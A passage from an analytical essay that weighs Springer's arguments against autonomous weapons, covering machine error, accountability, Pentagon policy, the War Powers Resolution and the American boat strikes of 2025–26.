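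The fact that nobody can undo a wrongful death is a reason to use whichever makes fewer mistakes, people or machines. Springer thinks people judge difficult situations better. In 2020 he conceded that a machine may recognise a face more reliably, but said people are much better at telling what the expression on it means. AI has improved so much since then that the comparison is a poor basis for a lasting rule. His case is stronger if it rests on the principle that someone must answer for every killing, however accurate the machine is.

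Springer's example of how people answer for killings is the 1968 My Lai massacre in Vietnam, in which, by his figure, American soldiers killed about 400 civilians. Lieutenant William Calley, who led them, spent only a few years under house arrest. Springer asks how anyone could account for such a massacre if a malfunctioning machine had carried it out. A sceptic could reply that the prospect of punishment did not prevent the massacre at My Lai, so losing it would matter little.

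My Lai also supports an argument for human control that does not depend on punishment, which is that a person on the spot can recognise an atrocity and try to stop it. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the American soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked.

### The South African gun

Springer illustrates machine error with an anti-aircraft gun in South Africa. In his telling, the army had invited its leaders to watch the gun shoot down target drones. When the crew switched it to autonomous mode, it turned towards the stands and opened fire because it had locked on to a portable toilet's fan, which was spinning at the same speed as the drones.

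He apparently means an accident at the Lohatla training centre in October 2007, but the record is very different from his account. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, defence minister Lekota (2007) told parliament that gunners were firing at targets on the ground, 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. They had set their eight guns to manual mode, in which the crew clamps the barrel in position. One gun jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung left and fired 15 to 20 rounds along the line of guns in under a second, killing nine soldiers and injuring fifteen.

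A board of inquiry blamed a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun, as Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota*. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of that type. The manufacturer had not told South Africa about a similar failure in another country. Engelbrecht (2008) wrote in *Software acquitted* that the board and the police ruled out a software fault and human negligence. Richard Young, a defence computing expert, disputed the finding on negligence because the stops that should have limited the gun's swing were apparently missing.

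The toilet fan seems to come from American tests in the 1980s. The Defense Media Network's *DIVAD Wasn’t a ‘Cure All,’ After All* describes how the M247 Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, locked on to a latrine fan instead of a fast-flying drone. In a later demonstration it swung its guns towards an audience that included members of Congress, and several people suffered minor injuries running for cover. The Pentagon cancelled the gun in August 1985. Springer has probably combined these incidents with the deaths at Lohatla.

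The fatal accident at Lohatla therefore involved no error of machine judgement, while the Sergeant York did make such an error but killed nobody. Lohatla also weakens his case on accountability. The gun was making no decisions of its own, yet three months after nine people died, the board had found nobody negligent and the minister had not decided whether to act against the manufacturer. The difficulty of holding someone responsible is therefore not unique to autonomous weapons.

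### Robots as combatants

In the 2019 article, Springer also compares robots against the four conditions for a lawful combatant, which he knew from his research on prisoners of war. He writes that robots cannot follow the conditions precisely but do not inherently violate them either, which creates a "very attractive gray area" that a president could exploit.

Some of the conditions would be easy to meet, since an army can paint an insignia on a robot and mount its gun in plain view. The requirements for a responsible commander and for obedience to the laws of war are harder, and they again raise the question of who is responsible for the machine. The status would also be pointless for a robot, because the main benefits are humane captivity and protection from prosecution for having fought.

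Most lawyers would avoid the problem by classing the robot as a weapon. The people who launch a missile must be lawful combatants and use it lawfully, but the missile itself doesn't have to meet the requirements for combatants, such as wearing a uniform. Treating robots the same way makes the gray area smaller than Springer suggests, though this works less well as machines take over more of the decisions for which the law holds combatants responsible.

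### Deptula's case for existing rules

David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, sees no need for a ban or heavy new restrictions (*An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). He holds that the laws of war already govern these weapons and that a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, supplies the remaining rules needed. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also requires the people who authorise or operate the weapons to take appropriate care and obey the law of war, which partly answers Springer's doubt about commanders.

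Deptula thinks autonomous weapons could make war more humane. Software does not get tired, hungry, frightened or vengeful. An uncrewed aircraft can watch a target for longer before anyone has to decide, and a more accurate weapon needs less explosive. On this view, My Lai supports the case for machines, because enraged men did the killing. He adds that Russia and China will develop the weapons anyway, so a treaty would restrain only the countries that comply with it.

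His point about rivals is strong, and Springer, who hopes for a ban led by the United States, has no good answer to it. His evidence that machines can choose targets well is weaker. Several of his examples, including the Javelin anti-tank missile, home in on a target a person has already selected. He also recalls ordering pilots over northern Iraq to drop bombs without explosives on air-defence weapons the Iraqis had placed near protected sites. This is a good example of restraint, but a human commander thought of it. He also argues that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate because by definition they select targets, but a machine can select the wrong ones.

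Others doubt that the directive is enough. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Pentagon's own National Defense University, calls it good and necessary but too limited in scope and depth for recent advances in AI. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on his own experience to argue for human judgement. In August 2009 his Ranger platoon fought for twenty-seven hours in the mountains of Afghanistan, in the conditions that Deptula expects machines to handle better. Ramos acknowledges in his title that people make terrible mistakes, but he still wants to keep them in charge.

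### American policy and the weapons in use

The Department of Defense first issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, told reporters that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

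The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attack. This distinction between defence and attack resembles Springer's, but the Pentagon uses it to decide which weapons need extra review, while he would use it to decide which to forbid.

The policy is also easy to change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticized the lack of a settled meaning for "autonomous weapons". International negotiators have no agreed definition either, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Nguyen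 and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command and not with outside regulators. This shows investigators where to look for a responsible person, but it does not settle whether a commander is to blame for a failure nobody could have foreseen.

Congress may write some limits into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep lethal force under human authority. Meanwhile, the military is preparing to use far more of these machines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new headquarters to bring together the services'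 scattered drone programmes, with initial operations due by October 2027.

Springer wrote in 2019 that nobody had openly tried to deploy autonomous lethal machines for attack. This was already doubtful, because the Harpy had been in service since the 1990s. The war in Ukraine had made it more doubtful by mid-2026, though most drones there still depended heavily on people. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and that a single small attack drone typically needs three to six people. Software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is routine.

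CSIS states that no country has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, but also that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems, including a drone called the V2U. Both can be true if "true autonomy" means that a drone can take a general goal and work out everything else, including its route and method of attack. Springer's objection does not require that much autonomy. A drone that finds its own target and strikes it without human input has all three features of the dark triad. If CSIS describes the V2U correctly, Russia was using such a weapon by mid-2026.

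## Whether robots make it easier to go to war

Springer also worries about how robots will affect the decision to start a war. This concern extends beyond the dark triad to any machine that keeps Americans out of danger. In his April 2019 article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he argued that such machines lower the political barriers to using force.

### The argument of 2019

Springer starts from the Constitution, which makes the president commander-in-chief but gives Congress the power to declare war. He thinks presidents have traditionally tried diplomacy, information and economic pressure before force, partly because open war provokes other countries. Another reason is that the American public reacts badly to casualties, so every decision to put troops in danger hurts a president politically.

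The United States has long used technology to reduce its losses in war. Springer puts American deaths in the Second World War at 418,500 and Soviet deaths at 24 million, and he points out that the Americans and British spent much of the war trying to bomb Germany into submission. In the Gulf War of 1991, stealth aircraft and other advanced weapons helped defeat Iraq. Fewer than 400 American troops died, more than half of them in accidents or from friendly fire.

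The first comparison overstates the role of technology. The Soviet total includes millions of civilians who died under German occupation, and the Red Army fought most of Germany's ground forces for three years before the Allies landed in Normandy. The 1991 figure is better evidence, although Iraq was a much weaker enemy.

Bombers began to reduce the political risk of using force, and Springer writes that the most advanced robotic systems "might essentially remove all political risk" from military operations. He adds that the systems' range and precision make force more tempting even if some of that risk remains.

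His last step concerns the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Richard Nixon's veto in 1973. It requires a president to report a military deployment to Congress within 48 hours and end it after 60 days unless Congress authorises it. Springer reads this as a law about sending people, so a president who sent only machines might not have to involve Congress at all, and could leave them fighting abroad indefinitely. He acknowledged that the aircraft of 2019 still needed sizeable ground crews fairly close to the fighting. In the podcast he recorded with Whitt the next year, he added that no family grieves for a robot, so "the political costs of risking your robots are almost nil."

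### The CIA and the military

Springer also described a legal gap that a president could already use to avoid reporting strikes. In federal law, Title 10 of the US Code governs the military, while Title 50 governs the intelligence agencies. Both the Department of Defense and the CIA have carried out strikes with remotely piloted aircraft, but the War Powers Resolution requires a president to report only what the military does.

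He is right about the resolution, and Congress left the gap knowingly. Senator Thomas Eagleton proposed extending the law to the CIA in 1973, and the Senate voted the proposal down. The two titles are only a shorthand, however, since the resolution is part of Title 50. A president who gives a mission to the CIA avoids the 60-day limit and most public debate. But a separate law requires the president to approve covert operations in writing and to inform the intelligence committees or, in exceptional cases, a handful of congressional leaders.

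### The wording of the resolution

The U.S. *War Powers Resolution* (1973) requires a president to report to Congress when "United States Armed Forces" enter hostilities or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. The president must also report when forces equipped for combat enter a foreign country's territory, airspace or waters, or substantially enlarge a combat force already there. Only actual or imminent hostilities trigger the 60-day limit on using forces without congressional authorization.

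Some of the wording supports Springer's view that the law is about people. One clause covers "members" of the armed forces who accompany foreign troops, and another allows the forces up to 30 extra days if they need the time to withdraw safely. But the 60-day limit applies to "any use" of the armed forces, and an Air Force drone squadron is part of the armed forces even if its pilots sit in Nevada. An armed drone over another country is also in that country's airspace and equipped for combat.

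Presidents have mostly read the reporting duty this way too. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* lists attacks from a safe distance that presidents reported as hostilities, including Bill Clinton's cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 and Donald Trump's strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. Cruise missiles carry no crew, so presidents of both parties had been reporting attacks by machines for two decades when Springer suggested that a future president might not have to report them.

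The more useful loophole has been the word "hostilities", which Congress did not define. In 1973 the House Foreign Affairs Committee said it had chosen the word because it was somewhat broader than "armed conflict", and that it could cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. Two years later the State Department's legal adviser defined it much more narrowly, requiring American units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. On that definition, an attack on people who cannot shoot back hardly counts. Springer was therefore right that keeping Americans safe could weaken the resolution, but the weakness was in the word "hostilities" rather than the phrase he identified.

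### Libya and the drug boats

President Barack Obama used this loophole in 2011, when American forces joined NATO's air campaign in Libya. His administration decided that the operation could continue past 60 days because it did not amount to hostilities, although the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed. The administration argued that the mission was limited and mainly supported allies, that American forces faced little danger, that the fighting was unlikely to escalate without ground troops, and that the United States was using limited means, including Predator drone strikes.

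Members of both parties objected. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved legislation stating that the operation, including its drone strikes, did count as hostilities. Ten members of the House sued Obama, but a federal judge ruled that they had no standing to bring the case. NATO's campaign went on until October.

The Trump administration made a simpler argument in 2025. On 2 September the military began attacking boats whose crews it accused of smuggling drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the Pacific. The White House reported the first strike to Congress on time. When the 60 days ran out in November, a senior official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* (2025) said the resolution applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". The official said the military was striking the boats largely with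 unmanned aircraft, and from too far away for the crews to endanger any Americans.

Danger to Americans was one of Obama's four factors, but under the Trump administration's reported theory, its absence seems to be enough to rule out hostilities. Just Security's *War Powers, Venezuela, Drug Boats, and Congress* warns that this theory would let a president wage an air war indefinitely without Congress. It also points out that the administration says it is in an armed conflict with the smugglers, which is odd if there are no hostilities. It adds that Congress wrote the resolution while trying to stop Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, so Congress must have meant the law to cover air attacks. This is good evidence that bombing can count as hostilities, but weaker evidence about bombing without risk, since the Americans who flew over Cambodia were in some danger.

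The boat strikes come close to what Springer predicted, but people still fly the aircraft. A ban on the dark triad would therefore permit the strikes, as it permits the Reaper. It would also do little about the political problem he describes, because distance between the attacker and the target is enough to cause it.

### Congress and the courts

Congress has not stopped the boat strikes. The Senate rejected one resolution against them in autumn 2025. On the campaign's first anniversary, House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution* (2026) announced another resolution and put the death toll at 227 or more. The military killed six people in a boat strike on 30 November, according to Ceder's *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (2026). By early December the toll had reached at least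 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people*.

Winning a vote in both chambers would probably not be enough either. The 1973 law let Congress order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. The Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* almost certainly made that provision unenforceable. Congress can still pass a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

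The courts have so far avoided the question. Relatives of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two Trinidadian men who died in a strike on 14 October 2025, sued the government in January 2026. They say the men were on their way home from farm work in Venezuela. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. According to The Center Square's *U.S. seeks dismissal of lawsuit over deadly boat strikes*, the department argued that the relatives had sued in the wrong court, under the wrong statute and without formal appointment to represent the men's estates. The department did not address whether the killings were lawful. The relatives filed an amended complaint three weeks later, and the ACLU's case page, *Burnley v. U.S.*, lists no ruling.

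An earlier case suggests that better paperwork might not help. The D.C. Circuit (2017), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a suit over an American drone strike in Yemen. It treated the decision to strike as a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the court's opinion, also wrote a separate one in which she asked who would check this power if judges would not.

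### Whether casualties restrain presidents

Three American operations are a rough test of Springer's first premise. The boat strikes put few Americans in danger, and the Senate refused to stop them. In January 2026 about 200 Americans landed in Caracas to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and six or seven were injured. Days later the Senate voted 52 to 47 to advance a resolution against further action in Venezuela. Congress reacted most strongly to the much larger war with Iran. In June 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 48 to adopt a House-passed resolution to end the war, as ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported.

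Opposition in Congress rose with the danger to Americans, as Springer would expect, but it also rose with the size of the operation, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. The House voted against the Iran war again in July, days after four American troops died in the Middle East. Roll Call's *Resolution calling on Trump to end Iran war approved in House* (2026) reports that the four Republicans who joined the Democrats were doing so for the second time, so the deaths apparently changed few votes.

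None of this restrained the president much. The White House said the June vote had "no significance". Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* notes that the administration had already continued the war past the 60-day deadline without authorisation. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* reported that the Senate rejected a further resolution in September. If a president can ignore the limit even in a war that puts American troops at risk, robots are not the cause of its weakness.

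Congress has also objected to a war in which few Americans were at risk. Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019) records that the Senate voted in December 2018 to end American involvement in Yemen, where the United States was helping a Saudi-led coalition, and that the House did the same two months later. Both chambers then passed the same measure, and Trump vetoed it in April 2019, the month Springer's article appeared. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, calls the Iran vote the first time since 1973 that both chambers had directed a president to remove forces from hostilities. Since both chambers had also passed the Yemen measure, that is probably true only of concurrent resolutions.

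Research on public opinion gives Springer more support. The political scientist John Mueller compared polls with casualty figures from Korea and Vietnam, and found that support for each war fell by about 15 percentage points whenever American casualties grew tenfold. By this pattern, support falls as much when casualties rise from 100 to 1,000 as when they rise from 10,000 to 100,000. Each early casualty therefore reduces support more than a later one does, and robots could let a president avoid those early casualties.

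James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested the effect of drones more directly. In survey experiments, they described military operations carried out by different means to Americans, who were more willing to support drone strikes than the use of ground troops. But a president without drones can often send bombers instead of ground troops, and bombers may be nearly as safe as drones for the side using them. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat.

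Springer doubts that Americans are especially afraid of casualties. In the 2020 podcast he said that the public will accept heavy losses if it thinks the aim of the war justifies them. (The transcript prints this under Whitt's initials, but it is evidently his answer to her question.) He gave a stricter condition in the 2019 article, where he wrote that the public tolerates casualties only when it believes national survival is at stake. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler, who studied surveys from the Iraq war, found that tolerance depended above all on whether people expected to win.

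The two remarks are compatible if casualties restrain presidents mainly in wars that voters consider unimportant. A president who can persuade the country that a war is necessary does not need robots to fight it. Robots matter most when few people would accept even a hundred deaths for the cause, and the boat strikes are probably such a case. This narrows Springer's argument, but the argument still covers much of what the U.S. military has done since 1945. Small operations can also grow. The boat strikes began four months before the Caracas raid and were part of the same pressure on Venezuela.

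The boat campaign has continued despite its expense. Elaine McCusker of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimated that it had cost nearly $1 billion after 25 strikes, or about $40 million per strike.

### What Springer fears would follow

Springer expects terrorist groups that cannot reach American soldiers to attack other Americans instead, such as tourists, embassy staff, exchange students and journalists, who have not accepted the risk of death as part of their work the way soldiers have. Each attack would give the president a reason to keep the robots fighting, and the war could go on indefinitely.

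Al-Qaeda was already choosing such targets before the United States had fired a missile from a drone in combat. It bombed two American embassies in 1998 and attacked New York and Washington in 2001. Springer's point about the length of the war is stronger. By his account, three presidents had relied on the authorisation that Congress passed in 2001, which has no time limit, to fight in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. But those presidents had little need for a loophole, because the 60-day limit does not apply once Congress has authorised a war.

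Springer told Whitt that he is "100% a pessimist" about autonomous weapons. He imagines political leaders commanding "machine mercenaries" that never ask why they are fighting or whether an order is constitutional. A president with such an army would no longer have to persuade anyone to follow. Springer thinks a formal declaration of war already gives presidents near-dictatorial powers, and one fear that keeps him awake is that a president would then refuse to negotiate an armistice.

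Human soldiers have not reliably refused questionable orders. People plan and carry out the boat strikes, for example, and the campaign has continued into a second year. Refusal probably matters more when an order is plainly criminal or needs thousands of people to obey it, as with a massacre or a coup. An army of obedient machines would remove that protection, whatever its effect on smaller wars.

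In his worst case, which he had described in 2015, a country fights on after losing its machines, and the other side's machines attack its people. He explained in the podcast that such a country could still hope to win, because states with inferior technology have sometimes won by accepting enormous losses. He said the result could amount to a holocaust or a genocide.

Some states do surrender sooner. France asked Germany for an armistice in June 1940, less than six weeks after the invasion began, when its armies were beaten but most of its people were unharmed. The Soviet Union lost far more in 1941 and kept fighting. Germany meant to destroy the Soviet state and kill or enslave much of its population. Springer's scenario is most believable in a war like that, where the losing side expects surrender to be no safer than fighting on.
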